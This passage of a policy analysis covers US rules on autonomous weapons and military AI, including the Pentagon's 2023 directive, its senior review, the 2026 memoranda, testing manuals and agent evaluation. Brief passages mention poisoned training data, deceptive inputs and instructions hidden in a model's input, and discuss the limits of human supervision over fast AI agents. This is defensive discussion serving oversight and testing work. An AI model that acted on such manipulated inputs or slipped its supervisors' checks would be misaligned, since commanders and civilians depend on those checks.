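A "specific group" means something like a particular flight of enemy aircraft; a model of aircraft is too general. By this test, a Collaborative Combat Aircraft would be semi-autonomous if the Air Force's "pilot-defined parameters" identified four aircraft on a screen, but autonomous if they covered any hostile aircraft in an area.

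The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear for homing missiles that find their target after launch. These count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker detects only the chosen targets. The same missile could therefore fall in either category depending on how a crew fires it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service, quoting a 2018 government paper, describes the term as flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The Service adds that human judgment does not require manual control. A commander who understands an autonomous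 weapon's limits and decides when, where and why to release it could be exercising enough judgment, even if nobody approves each shot.

This flexibility makes sense because a ship's crew could not approve every shot against 20 missiles arriving within a minute. But it also makes the rule hard to enforce, since two reviewers could read the text correctly and still disagree about the same drone. Campaigners want a stronger standard, "meaningful human control".

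Other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get input from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what the system will do and what they must do, and give them a clear way to switch functions off.

The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This goes further than the five principles of 2020, which leave out explainability. But the directive requires only "appropriate" technologies of this kind. An engineer might satisfy it by explaining how the team trained a network, without being able to explain why the network labelled a particular lorry as a launcher.

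### The senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

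| What the officials verify | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations of the controls, training and doctrine support it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards work, and someone is monitoring for changes in data, use and surroundings |
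| Correction | No separate requirement | Engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to fix unintended behaviour |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

Formal development begins only after the early design work, and "fielding" does not include tests, exercises or experiments, so a service can build and try out an early prototype before any of these officials reviews it. Using the prototype in real operations would count as fielding.

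Semi-autonomous weapons and three kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt from the senior review. The first kind, which includes Phalanx, is operator-supervised, defends crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and targets only equipment, such as incoming missiles. The second is similar but defends uncrewed vehicles. The third uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for instance by jamming it.

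The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. But the waiver covers only the review, so the services' general duties to test the weapon and check its legality still apply.

### One drone with and without an operator's choice

Suppose the Army develops a drone that carries four small missiles and a learned recogniser for missile launchers. It searches an area containing 200 vehicles, two of which are launchers. The recogniser finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles:

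true alerts = 0.95 × 2 = 1.9

false alerts = 0.01 × 198 ≈ 2

In one design, the drone sends pictures of the four flagged vehicles to an operator, who chooses which to attack. If the operator rejects both false alerts, the drone fires only at the two launchers. This design is a semi-autonomous weapon and is exempt from senior review. The Army still has to test it, carry out a legal review and train the operators, and Pentagon buying rules are supposed to require the Army to document why the exemption applies.

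In the other design, the operator draws a rectangle on a map, sets a limit of 40 minutes and orders the drone to attack any launcher it finds there. "Any launcher" is a general class of target, so the drone is an autonomous weapon. None of the exemptions applies, because the drone is attacking with lethal force and not defending anything. With the same recogniser, about two of its four missiles would hit the wrong vehicles. The three officials would have to decide whether the design adequately accounts for that risk. They would also check that the drone breaks off its attack or requests instructions when it leaves the rectangle or runs out of time.

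Both designs could use the same weights. If the Army built one drone that could switch between the two modes, the whole weapon would need senior review, even if operators planned to choose the targets themselves. A commander could not add the autonomous mode in the field without the same approval. A software update that let a Collaborative Combat Aircraft choose and attack targets without its pilot would also need this approval.

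The exemption for the first design assumes that the operator actually checks the pictures. If the operator approved all four, the result would be the same as with the fully autonomous drone, but no senior official would have reviewed the weapon. The experiments on automation bias suggest that operators would approve at least some of the false alerts.

The directive sets no numerical limit on how much retraining can change an approved weapon before it needs a new review. It requires one only if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Requiring six senior signatures for every new model would make the Navy's six-day update cycle impossible for an autonomous weapon, but if small changes never needed them, 60 in a year could produce a very different weapon from the one the officials reviewed.

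### Why targeting software falls outside

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven is software that recommends targets, so it does not need senior review, even when a missile is later fired at coordinates taken from it. TITAN and the planning tools in the DASH experiments are excluded for the same reason. The five ethical principles still apply to these systems, but three senior officials do not have to approve their design.

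The argument for the exclusion is that people have time to examine a recommendation before they act on it. At the pace one officer estimated for Maven, they would have 45 seconds. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat a software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right and change its definitions accordingly. Deciding where such a system ends would be difficult, since the chain could include a satellite's image recogniser, a 1980s database and a chat program that summarises reports. A narrower rule could require review of any software that ranks or nominates targets for lethal attack, which would cover Maven but not every office program that feeds it.

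Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers an update to a rewrite and warns that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. This confusion extends to the Pentagon, where an official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive doesn't guarantee this. It defines weapons that attack without further human input and sets out how officials can approve them.

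### What is public about the reviews

In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers. Developers may also have designed weapons to leave a choice to the operator partly to avoid the review, which would be a good result if the operator had a real choice.

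The Pentagon stayed silent about any reviews under the 2023 text, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) had urged it to make the reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. The Congressional Research Service notes that by March 2026 senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether reviews have hardly ever taken place, or whether they have stopped bad weapons or delayed good ones.

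### The revision that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is meant to speed up military and intelligence agencies' use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also calls for testing and for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It does not specify whether the senior review should be kept.

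The deadline was 3 September. No new text seems to have appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available, though an unpublished revision is possible. A law for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary of defense to tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so those committees should know of a revision even if the public does not.

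Annual review could help the directive keep up with the technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a new policy could be out of date within six months. But annual review could also let officials weaken the rules a little each year, attracting less attention than a single large change would.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the US military approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance on how US forces choose what to strike, without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, which is unclassified but unpublished. According to its report, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a new chapter on the future describes a move from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war "may require the joint force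 to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The operator of the invented drone would then watch it attack and be able to call it off, instead of choosing among four pictures. But the chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise any weapon. An autonomous weapon would still need senior review under the 2023 directive unless an exemption or a waiver applied.

The same edition warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and adds material on reducing civilian harm. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may be true now, but the doctrine anticipates that this might have to change.

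### What Congress must learn about waivers

The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The notice must include the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected length, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Until the end of 2029, an earlier law also requires annual reports to the same committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act added legal reviews to these reports.

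Even with the duty to report waivers, forces could use a weapon for almost a month before Congress heard about it. The law also does not cover exemptions, so a service that wrongly classed a drone as semi-autonomous would have no waiver to report. The law applies to any successor to the directive, but if a revision abolished the senior review, no waivers would be needed or reported.

### The Coons and Reed bill

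Three days after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, introduced a bill to put rules like the directive's into law, which would prevent a later administration from removing them by rewriting a policy. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would require a review before prototyping, earlier than the directive requires one, and each approval would expire after three years.

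The bill would also cover "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons. The recogniser in the hypothetical drone would probably need review even if an operator chose each target. It is less clear whether Maven would, because it is plainly an AI capability but the bill's exceptions include systems "that are not weapon systems".

In other ways the bill is weaker than the directive. One official, the under secretary for research and engineering, would carry out both reviews and would only have to consult the vice chairman before fielding. That under secretary now oversees the CDAO and the department's efforts to adopt AI faster, so the same office would promote AI products and review them. The bill also sorts weapons by whether a failure would pose little risk to life or a moderate to high one, but it does not set a stricter review for the riskier group.

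The bill would ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. It would allow a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defence committee objects within 30 days.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would require ways for operators to intervene, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central file of failures and near misses. These records could answer many questions about how a system chose a target. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have to update its directive on autonomous weapons with many of the same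 issues in mind.

The House and Senate had not agreed on a final act by 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If the final act omits the provisions, they may return soon. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and that Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January.

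### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth wants a single command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the services. In his speech of 30 September, he said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He argued that Ukraine showed the value of adapting quickly, not of any one type of drone. A team called Project Agincourt is to prepare the command over a year, with Owen West, formerly director of the Defense Innovation Unit, as its chief executive.

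The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets targets of 7 January for sending Trump the name of a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operations. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary laws.

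According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create a command without new legislation, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and special powers over budgets and buying may need a new law. The Senate committee has proposed a similar command. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for the Pentagon's plan in the defence act looked "tenuous" in early December.

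Bringing buyers and users together should get faults fixed sooner, because the people who see a drone fail could talk directly to the people who pay for its replacement. But it could weaken a useful check if the organisation that wants a weapon quickly also judges whether it works. The Senate's version would give its command authority over operational testing. The directive's senior review would then matter more, because the officials who sign it would be outside the command.

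### Whether approval should be faster

Supporters of faster approval argue first that a drone that needs permission for each attack is useless once an enemy jams its link, and that a competitor that updates its weapons every week can exploit a weapon that stays the same for a year. These are good arguments for building some autonomous weapons and updating them often, but weaker ones against the senior review, because there is no public figure for how long a review takes. If no weapon had to undergo a review between 2012 and 2019, reviews themselves cannot have delayed development in those years, although the prospect of one might have discouraged some projects.

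The Pentagon has also begun to treat delay as a danger. In a memo signed on 28 September, which covers only defences against drones, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days, according to the Pentagon's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. Officials can give temporary approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. Anyone who rejects a request must provide a signed explanation, ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. Neither account mentions a similar requirement for approvals, so officials may find it easier to approve a request than to reject it.

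A simple calculation shows when the argument about delay holds. Suppose drone attacks kill one person a month at a base, a new defensive gun would halve that, and full testing would take three more months. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the gun has a hidden fault that would kill ten friendly soldiers, and that testing would find it.

expected deaths from waiting = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5

expected deaths from skipping the tests = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

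On these numbers, the base should use the gun now. If the chance of a fault were 20%, skipping the tests would lose two lives and the base should wait. The decision depends on how likely a fault is, which is hard to know without testing. The argument is strongest for defensive weapons, many of which the directive already exempts from senior review. It is much weaker for a drone that hunts launchers, unless the launchers are about to fire.

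Officials also argue that people would remain accountable under faster approval. The Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command. But holding commanders responsible does not stop target-recognition software from mistaking buses for launchers, and it improves decisions only if commanders know the error rate and can refuse to use the weapon.

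Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, opposes a rushed revision mainly because of the danger to American forces and their allies. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy could try to cause such an incident, for example by placing a decoy launcher near an allied barracks to draw an attack from a hastily fielded drone. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this risk, and his questions covered targeting software as well as weapons.

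Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, made a similar point about testing. "Speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen," he said, in remarks carried by Puresource News. Because he supports military AI, his warning is harder to dismiss as general opposition to the technology.

One reply is that the 90-day deadline applied to rewriting a policy, not to fielding a weapon. A revision could set time limits for officials' signatures and leave the tests unchanged. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. But soldiers, who have a strong interest in weapons that won't hit them, have less direct interest in avoiding errors that harm foreign civilians. Horowitz also thinks Congress could usefully pass a law to keep people central to decisions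 about force.

On balance, the evidence supports faster paperwork much more than less testing. The Pentagon could strengthen its case by publishing how many senior reviews it has held and how long they took. An enemy could not learn how to defeat a weapon from these figures.

### Limits set by suppliers

Companies have also tried to limit how the military uses their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was running in Maven, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the changes because Hegseth had ordered in January 2026 that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use", which includes autonomous weapons because US policy allows them after review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that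 people should make the final decision to use force.

In February and March the Pentagon responded with measures that Liang calls unprecedented and coercive. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged the designations in court. In August a federal court in California found one of them to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

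NSPM-11 turned the government's position into a general rule. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on. Horowitz said that this part of the memorandum "clearly reflects" the dispute with Anthropic.

The government has a strong argument for the rule. If a supplier could switch off a model during an operation, soldiers might die because an executive disagreed with the mission, and voters cannot remove that executive. But if the officials who must approve changes are slow, the rule could delay a company's correction of a dangerous fault in a fielded model. It is unclear whether the ban on preventing use covers a model that the company trained from the start to refuse certain requests.

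The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency can make an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, and must report the exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. Unlike the law on weapon waivers, the memorandum does not require the agency to tell Congress.

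## Rules on testing, records and permission to operate

Mine-recognition systems and planning tools do not need senior review, so the main checks on them are tests of whether they work and a security approval called an authority to operate. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has tried to speed up both.

### The testing manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how the services should test AI in realistic conditions before and after they field it. It mainly covers systems trained on labelled examples, such as image and sonar recognisers.

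The manual distinguishes four datasets. Developers train the network on one and use a second to adjust its settings. Developers and testers share a third, which shows what the finished network can do. Testers withhold the fourth, the independent test set, from the contractor. This set can't contain any examples from the other three and must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

Withholding data matters because engineers can unintentionally fit a network to a known test. If they train 40 versions and keep the one that scores best on the shared images, part of its lead is luck with those images and will disappear on new ones.

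The ban on shared examples doesn't exclude near-identical images. A drone that passes the same mine twice records two slightly different images. If one goes into the training set and the other into the independent set, the network's test score counts a mine that was in effect already in its training data. Testers can prevent this by reserving whole sites for the independent set instead of individual images.

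Each programme's test strategy must also include model cards, like those planned for Project Linchpin, and data cards, which record each dataset's origin, labelling and intended use. Another paragraph of the manual calls for cards only "as necessary", which could give a reluctant programme office an excuse to omit them.

Several of the manual's other requirements suit the Navy's rapid updates. Testers have to consider whether shrinking a network to fit a drone changes its behaviour, track versions of the model and its data, and support returning to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. The manual also calls for measures such as recall (the share of real targets found) and precision (the share of alerts that are right). It sets no minimum for either, so each programme has to decide how many missed mines are acceptable.

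### Systems the manual does not cover

The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so its specific procedures do not apply to the Air Force's learned flight controllers or to the language models in Maven and GenAI.mil. Errors are hardest to count in these networks, though general rules on operational testing can still apply to them.

The manual's gap in testing against deliberate attacks is less serious than some critics suggest. Where live-fire testing applies, the manual requires it to include poisoned data and inputs designed to deceive the network. But Courtney points out that the manual has no mandatory stage of adversarial testing for the model itself, and warns that a system could pass its performance tests and still be easy for an enemy to fool.

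The larger weakness may be a shortage of people to enforce the rules. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual, decides whether programmes on its oversight list can depart from it. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The services' own organisations run the tests, so testing continued, but the office has to review fewer plans or spend less time on each. The figure of 46 was a target, and the office's current headcount is unclear.

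The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to send Congress a certification before eliminating certain red teams, which play the enemy in operational tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

### An assurance case for a mine recogniser

A test score alone does not establish that a system is ready. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe an assurance case as a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why evidence from the test applies to the system in service. For an invented mine recogniser, it might look like this:

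| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 31 finds at least 90% of three known types of mine |
| Conditions | Sandy seabed, 10 to 50 metres deep, drone 4 to 6 metres above it, mines not buried |
| Evidence | The network found the mine in 280 of 300 images withheld from the contractor |
| Argument | Testers ran the shrunken network on the drone's own computer, with images from sites not used in training |
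| Remaining doubt | Muddy seabeds, buried mines, new or disguised types, and sailors who dismiss a correct alert |

If the 300 images are independent, 280 successes are just enough to give 95% confidence that the true detection rate is at least about 90%. But if the images show only 30 mines, ten times each, and the network missed the same two mines every time, the score is still 280 out of 300. The network then found 28 of 30 mines, which supports a rate of only about 80%. A reviewer would then have to reject the claim or ask for tests on more mines.

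If the claim holds, a commander clearing a channel with 20 such mines should still expect the recogniser to miss up to two on average. The case does not support using the recogniser over mud, where the commander would need another method, such as divers.

The case also applies only to version 31. When version 32 arrives six days later, testers can keep the claim and conditions but must repeat the test. If they report each score to the developers, the withheld images gradually become a known test. The Navy would then have to keep adding new images, and the manual calls for the independent set to grow.

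Pentagon guidance supports assurance cases without clearly requiring them. The Department of Defense's (2025) guidebook on testing autonomous systems includes "assurance case arguments" among useful practices. Courtney writes of the manual's "assurance case pathway", but the manual's procedures do not use that term. Under those procedures, testers define where the system will operate, collect evidence and develop a rationale for its performance there, which is much of what an assurance case involves.

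### What an authority to operate establishes

An authority to operate concerns security. Assessors examine whether an attacker could use the software to enter a network, steal data or change what the system does. An official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. These checks do not test whether a mine recogniser can find mines.

Courtney's figure of three to six months or longer for this approval applies to all three services. The Army has an extra difficulty because approval for an office network does not automatically cover equipment in the field, where a model may run without a connection. If a company releases a new model every two months and approval takes six months, soldiers will receive a model that is three releases old.

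One solution, which the Navy may already use for its mine recognisers, is to approve a platform once and change the models inside it. Courtney thinks GenAI.mil could make this possible for language models. It would save time because the login system and network connections stay the same. The 2026 act instead sets mandatory timelines for officials who approve cloud-hosted software, though this may not help with a recogniser that runs aboard a drone.

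### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum, published by the Department of War (2026), requires the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for their latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. It makes the ability to meet this deadline a "primary procurement criterion". The memorandum also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth lists authorities to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers".

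The board could not cancel a test that Congress requires. It could probably waive data cards or the withheld test set, because these appear to be Pentagon rules. The board belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also approves developmental test plans for some of the largest programmes. The same official can therefore both approve a test plan and remove a requirement that slows the programme.

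The 30-day rule mainly affects commercial language models, because these are the models companies release to the public. The manual excludes generative AI because the procedures for testing it are immature. The Pentagon's shortest deadline therefore applies to some of the models it is least prepared to test.

### Whether delay is the greater danger

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not define alignment. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) uses the word to mean how closely a system's aims and behaviour match commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement.

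Hegseth sees military AI as a race that the side that learns faster will win. Commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's model may give up an advantage. Operators also find faults that laboratories miss, so the memorandum calls for their feedback "within days not years", followed by updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. According to the Department of War, Hegseth said in a speech that month that the department would treat barriers to testing and approval as "operational risks".

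This argument is strong when the software's mistakes are easy to see and do little harm. If a new model summarises maintenance reports better than the old one, delaying it for six months wastes mechanics' time, and they can usually correct a bad summary.

The case for fielding a system early to get feedback is weaker when users cannot see its mistakes. Sailors soon notice when a mine recogniser flags too many rocks, but they may learn about a missed mine only when a ship hits it. Early fielding would give developers plenty of feedback about false alarms and very little about missed mines, which are more dangerous.

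A newer model can also be better on average but worse for a particular mission. Suppose an old model misreads four of every 100 intelligence reports, spread evenly across languages. Its replacement misreads only two, but one of them is the only report in Persian, a language it always misreads. The replacement would be useless for reading Persian reports in a war with Iran, yet it would score higher than the old model on a short test that used a general set of reports.

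Browne, of the Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, would instead make alignment and "justified confidence" requirements for fielding a system. Their example is an armed drone that has to respect no-strike zones and ceasefires. They concede that complete assurance is impossible and that an AI may need thousands of simulated sorties, which takes time and money. They accept this because a failure in combat could do so much harm.

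The memorandum does not estimate either danger, and it applies the same judgement to office software and targeting tools. It requires metrics on speed, use, effects on missions and the "objectivity" of models, but does not specifically require error rates. Without error rates, the department would struggle to tell whether Hegseth's judgement was right.

### What the 2026 defence act requires

Congress took a more cautious approach in the defence act for fiscal 2026, signed three weeks before the memorandum.

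| Section | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Security policy for all the department's AI | Mid-June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report on current security practices | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Security framework for AI contractors | None for the framework; progress report by mid-June 2026 |
| 1533 | Team to assess AI models | 1 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Common assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assessments of all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |
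| 1535 | Steering committee on advanced AI | 1 April 2026 |
| 1535 | Committee's report to Congress | 31 January 2027 |

Section 1512 covers threats such as tampering with a model, stealing it, or hiding instructions in its input to make it misbehave. It also requires standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

Section 1513 extends security rules to contractors. The secretary must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025)). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the act, expects the department to favour speed, given the memorandum, and suggests that Congress will have to check whether the department weighs the two seriously.

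The assessment team under section 1533 could do the most to improve testing. The head of the CDAO is to lead it, and its framework must cover performance standards, test procedures, documentation and ethical principles, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). It is unclear whether the team exists. The Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of forming it but does not have to tell the public. Basumallik and colleagues discussed the deadline for forming the team in July 2026, a month after it passed, but did not report that the Pentagon had met it.

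Even if the team started on time, its framework is due almost 17 months after the memorandum. At the pace Hegseth wants, the services could field many generations of commercial models before then.

The compulsory assessments also miss some important software because they cover only "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users in the department each year, among other conditions. Maven easily passes that threshold, but a mine recogniser used by 200 sailors does not, although one missed mine could sink a ship. Basumallik and colleagues make a similar point about powerful models that only a few people can use.

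The steering committee under section 1535 is supposed to prepare policy for more advanced AI, including systems that approach or match human abilities across most tasks. It is made up of senior officials, has no staff or budget of its own, and is required to meet only once every three months. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans. Such requests may be the best way to find out whether the committee is active.

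### The software rule of September 2026

The Pentagon instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use "to generate or test software", MeriTalk reports. The record goes into a package of evidence about the software.

Suppose engineers use an AI coding assistant to write the program that sends sonar images to a mine recogniser, and the program silently drops every tenth image. Investigators could look up which assistant and version the engineers used, then search for the same fault in other programs. The instruction also treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires human approval when an AI changes a function that affects security or safety. The developers remain fully accountable for the result.

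The quoted wording covers AI that helps to make or test software. It may not cover the images used to train the recogniser itself, so investigators would still depend on a data card for those.

### Why one service can reject another's tests

The Navy does not have to accept, or even read, the Air Force's evidence that a model works. Courtney gives the example of software that predicts faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, its testers would start again, even though the machines have much in common.

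Some of this repetition is sensible, since salt water, different sensors and different repair crews could change the results. An assurance case makes these differences easier to find because it states the conditions under which its claims hold. Navy testers could accept the evidence on how the software handles missing sensor readings and repeat only the tests whose results could change at sea.

But the services also disagree about what counts as evidence. Each sets its own sample sizes, statistical methods and tests of resistance to attack. One might accept 300 mine images and another require 1,000 without either breaking a common rule. They may also label data differently. If one service's labels distinguish "mine" from "mine-like object" and another's combine them, a model cannot get a fair score on both test sets until someone relabels the images.

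Courtney proposes a joint certification board with three tiers. Office chatbots would go through automated checks within 72 hours. Software that supports missions, such as logistics tools and aids for intelligence analysts, would get a 15-day review that builds on another service's results. Weapons and targeting software would need a full assurance case. Each model would come with its cards, training history, results of attack tests and a list of components taken from other models.

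Matching the amount of testing to the possible harm makes more sense than setting one deadline for everything, but the tiers would be hard to apply. The report that wrongly linked a Chinese ship to a nuclear weapons programme in spring 2026 came from intelligence work, so the AI that helped write it might have received only the 15-day review. Courtney also expects the services to resist giving up their authority, and suggests returning it to them if the board misses its deadlines during its first 18 months.

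### Testing agents

AI agents make even a careful assurance case harder to trust. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they depend on eight assumptions, and that agents weaken all eight. For example, testers normally assume that the system in service is the one they tested. But if an agent stores notes, it changes whenever it adds one, even without a software update.

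An agent might read an old report of a missile launcher at a farm and save the location. If it searches again a week later, it could find its own note and count it as a second source. A commander might then see a target that two independent sources appear to have confirmed. Testers would miss this error if they started every trial with an empty memory.

Richard and colleagues recommend judging the whole path an agent takes, including the sources it opens and the tools it uses. An agent can reach the right location for a bad reason. The agent described above would have done so if the launcher had still been there. They also recommend limits that software can enforce while the agent runs, such as a block on using its own notes as evidence.

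Testers would also have to run each problem more than once, because an agent may act differently each time. If it proposes an unlawful target in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the fault. Testers would need 29 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95).

These methods could support narrow claims, such as that an agent plans resupply routes safely in one region using four named databases. Richard and colleagues do not think current evidence can support a broad claim that an agent is safe for command and control. They would give test results an expiry date, keep testing agents in service, and make a named owner responsible for any remaining doubt.

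The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network and relies on commanders to make the final decisions. Richard and colleagues warn that an agent's speed and opacity can leave a supervisor little time to catch an error, but they leave methods for testing human supervision to later research.

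## What auditors and surveys have found

In the summer of 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, asked officials from ten military AI projects how they were applying the Pentagon's guidelines. It published their answers on 14 October 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence*.

### Ten projects

GAO asked ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. They were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, three defence agencies, and the commands for special operations and cyber warfare, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the report. The projects included target recognition and AI agents. GAO's ten were less than 3% of the 378 uses of AI the department had reported by February 2026.

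Six of the ten officials said their teams had "identified risk(s)" in using the project in operations, and the other four had not, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story. A team that never tested its recogniser in fog, for example, could not report that it misses half the vehicles there, so the six projects are not necessarily worse run than the other four. The totals do not show whether those four looked for risks and found none.

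Four officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six Responsible AI tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) makes the stronger claim that none of the requirements in those four cases matched the tenets. The officials' answer is probably the most serious in the survey, because suppliers are bound by the requirements. If a drone's requirements do not mention logging the version of its network, the supplier can leave the log out or charge extra for it.

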